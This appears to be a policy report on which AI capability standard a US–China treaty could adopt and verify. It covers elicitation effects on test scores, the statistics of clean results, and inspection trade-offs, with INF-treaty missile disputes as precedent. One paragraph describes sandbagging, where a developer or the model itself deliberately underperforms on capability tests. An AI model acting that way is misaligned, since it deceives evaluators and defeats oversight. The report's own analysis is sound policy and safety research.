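# Which AI capability standard the United States and China could verify and accept

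## Three standards for an AI capability limit

An AI capability limit is a rule that attaches a duty or a ban to what an AI model can do. It might forbid a developer to release any model that can break into industrial control systems unaided, or require the developer to guard such a model. Other proposed limits restrict inputs, such as the number of chips in a data centre or the amount of computing used in training. A capability limit addresses the danger more directly than a limit on chips, but somebody has to decide what "can" means. It could cover abilities that a model has already shown, abilities that it shows only when skilled testers work on it for weeks, or abilities that would appear only under a method nobody has tried yet.

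An agreement between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, would cover different models depending on which of these meanings it adopted. The two governments are talking about AI, but neither has published a capability limit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a plan for regular talks, and *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported an understanding on military uses.

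### What a threshold looks like

A capability threshold is a level of ability at a stated task that triggers the duty or the ban once a model reaches it. AI companies already set such thresholds for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, quotes the definition used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic sets the level in advance and has to strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches it, because the model then poses more risk under the existing ones. One of its thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Another was the ability to "significantly help" people with an undergraduate science education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

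The review marked these thresholds down for vagueness. Only one included a fairly precise number, and the company did not say how it would measure it. A company can use a word like "significantly" because it decides what the word means, but two rival governments would each interpret the word in their own favour. A treaty would probably need something cruder, such as a fixed list of tasks and a percentage.

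### Why one model has many scores

Even a percentage score only partly specifies a capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". When testers change those conditions, the score changes, often by more than the gap between competing models' scores.

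A model's test score depends partly on the software around it. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so for long tasks engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only the scaffold changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under a standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. That gain is about twice the gap between the highest and lowest scores of six leading models under the standard scaffold, which ranged from 41.0% to 45.9%. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under one scaffold and 34% under another. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and the paper's argument is limited to long tasks and models of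 similar ability.

Computing time also affects how well a model performs. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 11.0% of tasks with a budget of $5 per task and on 19.2% with $10. Retrying helped little because the agents tended to repeat their mistakes, but feedback from a failed run raised success rates by five to seven percentage points. The gains shrank as budgets grew, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to set a fixed testing budget in a treaty, but success rates that have levelled off with one kind of effort may rise again with another.

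Prompts and further training also affect a model's score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among large AI developers, recommends putting the same question in several wordings, so that a score does not depend on one phrasing. Safety training can lower scores, because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a test of pathogen knowledge, however much it knows. Some developers therefore keep copies that refuse less, for testing only, and may train those copies further on the dangerous subject.

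*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) illustrates how small losses from imperfect test settings compound. If nine settings are each slightly wrong, and each keeps 95% of the model's full performance, the test shows 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of what the model could do. At 90% each, it shows 39%. The paper concedes that these figures are only illustrative, because real settings interact and can make up for one another. It concludes that a capability claim without its test settings is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

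Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best through prompts, tools, extra computing time and further training. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of software tasks under low elicitation and 62.2% under high elicitation. A measured score is best read as a lower bound on what a model can do. METR, an independent testing organisation, treats its own measurements that way, even though it put two to three engineer-weeks into tuning the scaffolds for two of the models it tested.

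Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below true ability on a test, whether the developer or the model causes it. A developer could train a model to fail certain questions or give the testers a poor scaffold. A model could also hold back without any instruction from its developer, which is why some definitions of capability mention effort. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes one such definition from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It also separates competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is showing it. Tests measure performance, but a capability limit is meant to restrict competence. The philosophical definition also leaves open whether a model that would succeed after two more weeks of training is capable today, which treaty drafters would have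 to settle.

### The standards as treaty clauses

Under a demonstrated standard, a model counts as capable only if a recorded run has shown the ability. An illustrative clause:

> A model falls under this limit once any recorded run of that model has completed half or more of the Agreed Tasks.

The evidence here is a log with a date and a score. A developer who would rather not know the result can easily avoid it by never running the tasks, or by running them with little effort.

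Under an elicitable standard, a model counts as capable if testers can bring the ability out with an agreed kind and amount of effort:

> A model falls under this limit if testers working within the budget in Annex A can get it to complete at least half of the Agreed Tasks.

Annex A is the elicitation budget, which limits the testers' work. It might allow, for example, four engineers for three weeks, a fixed amount of computing per task, a list of permitted tools and a capped amount of data for further training. Negotiators would probably spend most of their time on this annex. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, which makes sense for a company worried about criminals. Under a treaty, the same reasoning would lead to a very large budget, because the party best able to elicit a capability is the state where the model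 was developed, which can use its best laboratory. The choice of tools would also affect how the two countries' models compare. Zhang and colleagues report that adding one search tool was enough to reverse the order of MiniMax 2.5, a Chinese model, and the American Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro.

Under a possibility standard, a model counts as capable if any method, known or not, could bring the ability out:

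> A model falls under this limit if any method, known or unknown, could enable it to complete at least half of the Agreed Tasks.

This standard comes closest to what people fear, because an undiscovered ability is just as dangerous as a known one. Read literally, it also covers far too much, because "any method" would include retraining a model on the test answers, which could let many harmless models pass the test. Drafters would have to separate methods that bring out an existing ability from methods that add a new one, but further training can do either, with no obvious line between the two.

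### One model, three verdicts

Suppose the limit is a score of 50% on a task set. A model's best recorded run scores 30%. In an agreed test, run within an agreed elicitation budget, the model scores 55%. A year later, somebody finds a method that raises the same model's score to 70%.

| Standard | Before the agreed test (best record: 30%) | On the day of the test (55%) | A year later (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
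| Demonstrated | Under the limit | Over, if the test run goes on record | Over |
| Elicitable | Not yet known | Over | Over |
| Possibility | Not yet known | Over, since a working method exists | Over |

With only the developer's 30% on file, the model passes the demonstrated standard. It would keep passing until someone ran the agreed test, which that standard does not require anyone to do. At 55%, the model fails both the elicitable and possibility standards. The 70% does not affect any verdict that day because nobody knows it. It is not in any log for an inspector to find, and the developer could not disclose it.

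This ignorance does no harm if the limit is 50%. If the limit is 60%, the model is under it on the day of the test by the demonstrated and elicitable standards but over it by the possibility standard, and neither government can tell that it is over. Under that standard, a state could release the model in good faith and be in breach as soon as it did so. When the 70% method is discovered, one recorded run with it puts the model over the limit under the demonstrated standard. Under the elicitable standard, the verdict changes only if the new method fits the old budget or the parties revise the budget to allow it.

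The Frontier Model Forum describes the same problem in company testing, where a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass the same test with later ones. It mentions leaving a margin for better techniques and treating results as valid only for a limited time. A treaty could do both, but nobody can know on the day of the test how wide the margin has to be. With the limit at 60%, a trigger at 50% would have caught the model in the example, but a trigger at 58% would have missed it.

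### Checking a rival

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Between states, verification usually begins with declarations, in which each side lists what it has. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checks separately whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). A government could report a model's score truthfully but omit a better run or a better model.

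States also watch each other from outside. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how Soviet objections to inspectors on Soviet soil delayed arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on national technical means, meaning a state's own satellites, sensors and other instruments for watching another state. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 bound each side not to interfere with the other's instruments, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, borrows that wording. Such instruments are less useful for verifying a capability limit, because a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show how a model scored on a test.

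That leaves on-site inspection. The draft AI treaty would let any party request an inspection of any place under another party's control to clear up a suspected breach. Under a capability limit, inspectors would eventually have to test the rival's model. Scher and Thiergart say it would be difficult to confirm that the model being tested is the right one, keep the process secure for both sides, and make the tests effective. They warn that even if engineers solve the first two problems, the tests may still not be effective, because the science of evaluation is young.

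Verifying an AI limit between rival states is very different from a government auditing its own companies. A government can compel a company to hand over documents, question its staff under oath and close it down, and a company that cheats has to fool an opponent with far greater resources. In a treaty between rivals, the party that might cheat is a state that can use its intelligence services and best engineers, and no court has authority over both sides. The inspected state also has reason to distrust the inspector, because a foreign expert who learns enough about a model to judge its abilities may also learn how to copy or attack it.

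The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare mainly because monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to assure the other side that it is complying, yet not so transparent that it threatens the state's security. A capability standard therefore has to be one that the other side can check and that both sides would sign. These requirements can conflict. A tester with a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could check a great deal but could also run and retrain the model, and it is hard to imagine either government handing over the weights of its best system. A standard that required no access would be easy to sign but might be worth very little.

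Domestic industry can also affect whether a country consents to a standard. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. AI companies also have secrets to protect and might well lobby against verification too.

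## What a test can and cannot prove about capability

Formulas make the difference between the three standards exact. Let s(m) be the share of the Agreed Tasks that a model completes when testers use method m. A method consists of the prompts, scaffold, computing time and any further training that the testers use. Let T be the limit, say 50%, and b the elicitation budget.

| Standard | A model counts as capable if |
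|---|---|
| Demonstrated | max s(m) ≥ T over the methods used in recorded runs |
| Elicitable | max s(m) ≥ T over the methods that fit within b |
| Possibility | max s(m) ≥ T over all methods, known or unknown |

If one method takes the model past T, that proves the model is over the limit under the possibility standard, which covers all methods. It also proves the model is over under the demonstrated standard if the run was recorded, and under the elicitable standard if the testers stayed within the budget. A developer who needed six months of engineering to reach 55% has breached a demonstrated limit and a possibility limit, but not an elicitable limit that allows three weeks. A success can mislead, for instance if the answers leaked into the training data, but investigators can look into a single suspicious run afterwards.

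A failure to reach T proves much less. Under the demonstrated standard, a model is under the limit if no recorded run reaches T, even if it might have done so with more effort. The elicitable standard is harder to apply, because a team with a three-week budget will try perhaps a few dozen of countless possible methods. A suspicious rival can always claim that better testers would have got more out of the same three weeks. Drafters can deal with this by making the result of the agreed test final, just as a driving test determines who gets a licence without establishing how the candidate would have driven for another examiner. A failure then also puts the model under the limit by the elicitable standard.

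Testing can show that a model breaches a possibility standard but never that it complies, because even if a thousand methods have failed, the next one may still work. The same rule would not solve this problem, because it would replace the possibility standard with an elicitable one.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that even a clean result on a company's test gives only a lower bound on the risk. They also found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with the safeguards on, so a clean result may mean only that the model refused.

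A few failed tests and some common sense are enough to conclude that a weak model couldn't break into a power station, even though they don't prove it. Models just under the limit are harder to judge, and they are also the ones the two governments would argue about.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Even for a single method, a clean result leaves some doubt, and it is easy to calculate how much. Suppose testers give a model the same dangerous task n times, the attempts are independent, and the model fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p, using natural logarithms:

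(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With 100 failed attempts, the bound is 3% at 95% confidence. If the true success rate were 3% or more, 100 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Such a run is more likely to turn up if the two countries test many models. If a state submitted twenty models, each with a true rate of 3%, it should expect about one of them to fail all 100 attempts.

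Lower success rates can matter too. A model with a true rate of 1% would fail all 100 attempts about 37% of the time. Somebody who then made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, since the chance of failing every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. How bad this is depends on the task. Hackers can see whether a break-in worked and keep trying until one does, so a 1% success rate may be nearly as useful to them as a 100% one. But somebody with 100 recipes for a pathogen, of which one is correct, may have no way to tell which one it is.

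Ruling out lower rates takes proportionally more attempts, from 300 for a bound of 1% to 30,000 for a bound of 0.01%. At $10 per attempt, the larger of the two budgets in the CyberGym-E2E benchmark, 30,000 attempts would cost $300,000, a small sum for a government. Tasks that take an agent days would cost far more.

The attempts also have to be independent, and with AI agents they often aren't. The agents in CyberGym-E2E tended to repeat their mistakes. In the extreme case, where the wording of the prompt decides whether the model succeeds, 100 attempts that use only ten wordings provide no more evidence than ten attempts. The bound then rises from 3% to about 26%.

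Chance matters less when the limit is a score, such as 50% of a task list. A model that scores 30% on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so it is well below the limit. But all of these figures apply only to the method the testers used, and the possibility standard is mostly about other methods. More attempts reduce the uncertainty about the tested method, but they cannot show whether a new one would raise the score to 70%.

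### The incentive not to test

Negotiators who give up on the possibility standard might fall back on the demonstrated standard, but the evidence for that standard is a log kept by the state that is subject to the limit.

Under a demonstrated standard, a developer who wants to stay under the limit has nothing to gain from a test. Only the best recorded run counts, so another run can raise the model's record but never lower it. If the limit is 50%, a model that completes 45% of tasks on average has about an 18% chance of reaching it by luck in a single run on 100 fresh tasks. After ten recorded runs, the chance that at least one has reached the limit is about 87%. A government that wants to keep using such a model has a reason to stop testing it, to test it without keeping records, or to end each run after the 49th success.

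American sanctions law once created a similar incentive. According to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, President Clinton admitted in 1998 that automatic sanctions on foreign entities that spread missile or nuclear technology put "enormous pressure" on the executive branch to "fudge an evaluation of the facts". A government would presumably feel even more pressure when judging its own most valuable models than when judging foreigners. The standard could also do harm beyond the treaty. Companies now test their models for dangerous abilities partly to learn what to guard against, and the standard would penalise them for finding any.

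The treaty could require every new model to attempt the Agreed Tasks before release, with the results recorded. To make that requirement meaningful, the treaty would also have to specify how hard testers must try to draw out a model's capabilities, known as an elicitation budget. Otherwise, a developer could comply by giving the model a bare prompt and no tools.

If testing is compulsory, a demonstrated standard is in practice the same as an elicitable standard. The agreed test becomes one of the recorded runs, so the best recorded score is always at least as high as the score on that test. Any model over the elicitable limit is therefore also over the demonstrated limit. The one difference is that a better run outside the test's budget also counts if someone logs it, which gives developers a small incentive not to log such runs.

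Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a more general trade-off of this kind, using a hypothetical treaty that caps the computing used to train AI. Ideally, the condition for raising the cap would track the real level of risk, which Finke calls accuracy, and everyone could tell whether it had been met, which is verifiability. More verifiable conditions are generally less accurate. Anyone can check whether a fixed expiry date has passed, but the date is unrelated to whether AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge the risk itself, but the governments might not accept its judgement.

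Finke does not discuss capability standards, but they seem to fit the trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. The possibility standard is the most accurate and the hardest to verify, while the demonstrated standard is the least accurate and the easiest to verify. The paper ranks accuracy above verifiability, partly because it assumes that governments will take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably care more about verifiability and less about accuracy.

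### What the inspector gets to see

Even a well-specified test requires access to the model, and access is risky for the state that grants it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out this problem as a game between two states. One of them could arm in secret, and the other watches. In each period, arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The watching state notices an attempt with probability τ, which goes up if the first state admits inspectors. S is the total that the two states gain by having a deal, and a cheat who gets caught loses the benefit of it. The first state can be persuaded to comply if

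δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

G is how much better off the cheating state would be if it were armed than if it were caught and punished, and δ, a number below one, discounts the future. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the cheating is discovered, either because the arming succeeds and everyone can see the result, or because it fails and the watching state notices the attempt.

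This inequality holds only if τ is above some minimum. But τ must also stay below a maximum, because inspectors learn other secrets too, and past a certain point the watching state would do better to exploit those secrets than to keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible that both states would keep.

The inspectors in this model can miss cheating but never report it falsely, which is roughly how a capability test works. Their detection rate never has to reach 100%, because both sides gain from the deal and a good chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating. So a test's inability to prove compliance does not by itself rule out a deal.

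The threat of detection helps the elicitable standard much more than the possibility standard, because it deters only deliberate cheating. Under the possibility standard, somebody could discover a new elicitation method a year after a model's release and show that a state had been in breach all along, even though the state never decided to cheat.

One of the game's assumptions also fits AI badly. Coe and Vaynman assume that successful arming becomes public at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. But a state whose model has found secret flaws in a rival's software would have good reason to keep quiet, because the rival could fix them if it learned of them. The chance of exposure would then fall from λ + τ(1 − λ) to τ, so the inspections would have to be better.

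The historical cases in the same paper show how risky it can be for a state to give inspectors access. Iraq had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors who wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that had been responsible for hiding the weapons work. That office also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons. If China refused to let American testers near a model, or the United States refused Chinese testers, the refusal would be just as hard to interpret.

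Negotiators sometimes find a way to narrow inspectors' access. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, but later decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 became possible after American officials proposed access to a single production plant. They also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. A capability test would need a similar arrangement that gives inspectors a score and very little else.

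In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classified 24 military technologies by two features. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would see. Widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control, which includes cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and recent space technology. The only agreement they found on any of these was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

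The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s are probably the closest parallel to a limit on AI capability. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to show that it would not be used as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because anti-satellite abilities were "inherent in some systems developed for other missions". The ban would in effect have been a possibility standard, since it would have covered what a spacecraft could do, regardless of its purpose.

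Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well, because any sign of military use would be hidden deep in the code and both armies and companies will use AI for many purposes. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capability, although states could then respond only after the damage is done. Their view of AI is a forecast, since AI was not one of their 24 cases.

Some capability limits would not require an inspector to work out whether a model is military or civilian. A ban on any model that can break into industrial control systems is one example, because it would cover both kinds. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the years between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. That would have been easier to verify than a ban on military vehicles alone, but the economic cost might have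 been too high. An AI limit could face a milder form of the same objection, because the skills that let a model break into a system also help the system's owner find and fix its flaws.

### How much checking is enough

If no test can prove compliance, someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious events. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests. According to *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes 2021), Soviet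 resistance to the seven inspections, together with poor detection technology, also held back talks on verifying limits on chemical and biological weapons.

Both numbers were political judgements, according to Daley, and a rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the instruments left 50 ambiguous events a year, one of which was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would find it 6% of the time with three visits and 14% with seven. Good intelligence about where to look would improve both figures, but there is no obvious reason why either should count as enough. The size of an elicitation budget would also be a political judgement. Three weeks of testing would find more than two weeks would, but negotiators would have no formula for deciding how much testing is enough.

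Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, describes how the American idea of "adequate" verification changed. In the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States wanted proof that intrusive inspections worked before it would accept any limits. In the 1960s, a group of strategists known as the Cambridge community argued for a less demanding standard. They thought satellites and other national technical means were adequate for modest limits if they would discourage serious cheating, or reveal it early enough for the country to protect itself. Secretary of State James Baker later made the standard stricter again. The New Atlantis reports that he also wanted to be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. Gallagher argues that technical experts cannot settle how much verification a state needs, because the answer depends on political beliefs,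 such as what leaders think about their rivals and about the uses of nuclear weapons.

People who oppose an agreement can exploit this. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that opponents of significant arms control made the real difficulties of verification worse to block agreements. The Reagan administration eventually announced that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. A separate article, *The politics of verification* (1993), argues that opponents misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treated them as a fatal flaw.

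One of their arguments resembles the problem of the untried method. The physicist Albert Latter had calculated that a bomb exploded in a large underground cavity would be much harder to detect. Daley notes that the effect was real, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and other signs that could reveal the test. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest, while supporters stressed its difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. In a dispute over an AI treaty, a sceptical senator could always name an elicitation method that the testers hadn't tried, and nobody could prove that it wouldn't work.

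Daley argues that with AI these problems make each other worse. If China restricts what American monitors can see because it fears espionage, the Americans become less sure that China is complying. Opponents of the agreement in Washington then point to the uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes China more afraid of espionage. Better AI can speed up the cycle, because software that searches monitoring data for violations can also extract secrets from it, perhaps years later.

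Daley draws this argument from history and applies it to an agreement that would require states to declare large training runs, not to capability tests. The cycle would probably be worse for tests, because anyone who doubts the result will ask for more days with the model, more tools or permission to retrain it, and each of these would teach the inspectors more about how the model works.

Daley proposes two ways to slow the cycle, but concedes that they would not stop it. First, the inspected state should be able to check what data the monitors collected, kept and passed on, though it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state. Second, a panel that both sides trust should test claims about possible cheating, so that an objection needs some evidence before it leads to new demands for access. The technical work could start before there is a treaty. The Group of Scientific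 Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI negotiators would have to work much faster, because the tools and prompts in an elicitation budget could be out of date within a year.

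## Missile treaties that counted what had been tested

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote demonstrated standards, based on what had been tested, into several of their missile treaties. These standards suited missiles because armed forces rarely rely on a missile that has never flown, and each side could usually watch the other's test flights from outside its territory. The rules worked less well for weapons that could perform below their best in a test, or whose purpose an observer couldn't determine.

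### Two ways to measure a missile's range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along an arc, while a cruise missile flies on wings with its engine running. The treaty listed existing missiles by name, so nobody had to measure their ranges. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet*, the SS-23 was listed because the United States insisted, although the Soviets held that it had never flown 500 km in a test.

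Article VII of the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), in the Arms Control Association's copy, set general rules for determining the range of new missiles. A ballistic missile's range was "the maximum range to which it has been tested". A cruise missile's range was the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured over the ground from launch to impact.

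The rule for ballistic missiles is a demonstrated standard. The rule for cruise missiles is closer to an elicitable standard, because it counts the distance a missile could cover under set conditions, even if nobody has ever flown it that far. It is narrower than a possibility standard because it excludes the range the missile might have if engineers rebuilt it with a bigger fuel tank.

The physics of the two weapons probably explains the difference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a ballistic missile follows a predictable path, so observers can measure its range fairly easily. A cruise missile can turn in flight and land well short of its maximum range, which also depends on its altitude and route. A single flight therefore reveals little about that maximum, and analysts also need other data,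 such as the missile's weight and fuel capacity. If the treaty had counted only the longest test flight, either side could have built a cruise missile with a range of 2,000 km and never tested it beyond 499 km.

A developer can stop a test short of an AI model's best performance, just as a country can end a cruise missile's test flight short of its maximum range. But fuel and weight physically limit a missile's range, and engineers can estimate the maximum without a test flight. Nobody knows how to calculate from a model's weights the highest score that any method could get out of it.

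The rule for ballistic missiles had a loophole. A missile that had flown even once beyond 5,500 km, the top of the banned range, counted as an intercontinental missile, which other treaties limited but did not ban. American senators noticed this in 1988, and Maynard Glitman, the lead US negotiator, confirmed their reading. The State Department later said the ban could still apply if the missile had made its long flight in a different configuration from its later, shorter ones. It did not say whether Moscow agreed.

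Russia's RS-26 missile later had a test record of this kind. After a failed first launch, it flew about 5,800 km in May 2012 and about 2,050 km in each of two later tests. Some analysts called this a violation, but the US government never did. An AI treaty with several tiers would have the same gap if a higher tier had lighter duties than a lower one, because a developer could then escape a ban by showing more ability.

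### The 9M729 dispute

The dispute that ended the INF Treaty was about a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, and began with an exemption in Article VII. The treaty banned only ground-launched missiles, but engineers often test missiles for ships and aircraft from land. Article VII therefore let a cruise missile not meant for ground use fly any distance from a fixed launcher at a test site, if the launcher was used only for tests and looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

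Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, set out the American case in November 2018 in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. He said Russia first flew the 9M729 "well over 500 kilometers" from a fixed launcher, as it was allowed to do with a naval missile, and then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself, but together they gave Russia a long-range missile that it could fire from a truck.

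If this account is right, Russia was exploiting the exemption for test launchers rather than the definition of range. The short flights gave it no legal protection, because the rule for cruise missiles defined range by how far the missile could fly. The exemption didn't really apply either, since Russia meant to base the missile on the ground. But whether it applied depended on what Russia intended for the missile, and the long flights did not reveal that.

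The three standards from earlier in the report would have treated the missile differently:

| Standard | Verdict on the 9M729, if the American account is right |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated, counting only flights from mobile launchers | Allowed, because those flights stayed under 500 km |
| Demonstrated, counting every flight | Banned after the first long flight |
| Elicitable, with an agreed flight on a full tank | Banned, if Russia supplied a genuine missile |
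| Possibility | Banned, along with any missile that a bigger tank could carry past 500 km |

Counting every flight would have been the simplest fix, but it would also have stopped both countries from testing long-range naval missiles on land. An AI treaty could face a similar choice if it exempted research models. A developer could test a model at full strength as a research system, then register the same weights as a product and test them with a poor scaffold. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count every run of the same weights, whatever the developer called the model.

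The Americans took years to connect the two sets of flights. They knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile. Rose Gottemoeller, then the under secretary of state for arms control, told Congress in 2015 that they learned only "later in the test series" that it was ground-launched. The Obama administration briefed members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. Some senators suspected the administration of delaying the news to protect another treaty, New START, during its ratification debate. The Congressional Research Service thinks the United States probably needed data from more than a few launches to reach a confident finding.

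Proving the charge in public was harder still. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that the Americans would have needed advanced methods to show that both launchers had fired the same missile. One such method is intercepting telemetry, the radio data a missile sends to its engineers during a test. Disclosing such evidence reveals what a country can intercept. The United States did give Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of companies that built the missile and the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis. Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the Americans had detected the missile.

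Russia denied the accusations and acknowledged that the missile existed only after the United States published its name in late 2017. In November 2018, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov said that Russia had fired the 9M729 to its maximum range in September 2017 and that it had covered "less than 480 km". NATO's *The INF Treaty* (2019) says the United States raised its concerns with Russia more than 30 times, and the White House's *Restoring Accountability to Arms Control* (2019) counts more than 30 meetings over nearly six years. Two of these were sessions of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's body for such disputes, and neither settled anything. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty lapsed that August.

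Better evidence of the missile's range emerged after the treaty ended. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) cites a Reuters report in which Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had launched the 9M729 23 times since late August 2025. One missile reportedly flew more than 1,200 km on 5 October. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to publicise such a finding, but analysts also reviewed images of debris marked 9M729. Russia could have improved the missile since 2017, so the flight doesn't prove what the earlier version could do. Still, the flight is hard to reconcile with a maximum range of 480 km and is consistent with the 2,500 km estimate in CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)*.

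### Russia's side of the argument

Russia complained throughout that the United States had not shown it conclusive evidence. In January 2019 Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not fly to a banned range. Andrea Thompson, the US under secretary of state for arms control, replied that an inspection would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel". The United States would accept only the destruction of the missile and its launchers.

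Thompson had a point, because a short flight under Russian control would have proved little about the missile's maximum range. But if no inspection could have cleared the missile, Russia could not have proved its compliance even if it had complied. Russia still held a display for foreign military attachés and the press. It said the 9M729 was slightly longer than a similar permitted missile because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, not extra fuel. American and NATO officials stayed away.

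Russia made three accusations of its own. The first concerned the target missiles used in US missile defence tests, one of which flew about 1,000 km. The second concerned armed drones, which fit parts of the treaty's definition of a cruise missile because they are unmanned and fly on wings. The United States replied that the treaty allowed old rocket stages to be used in research, and that drones, unlike missiles, return and land.

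The third accusation, about American launchers in Romania and Poland, was more serious. The United States began operating a missile-defence site in Romania in 2016 and planned another in Poland. Both used a version of the Mk-41, a launcher that on warships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as defensive interceptors. Russia argued that a Mk-41 on land was therefore a banned cruise-missile launcher. The United States answered that the land version had never launched a ground-launched cruise missile and lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk.

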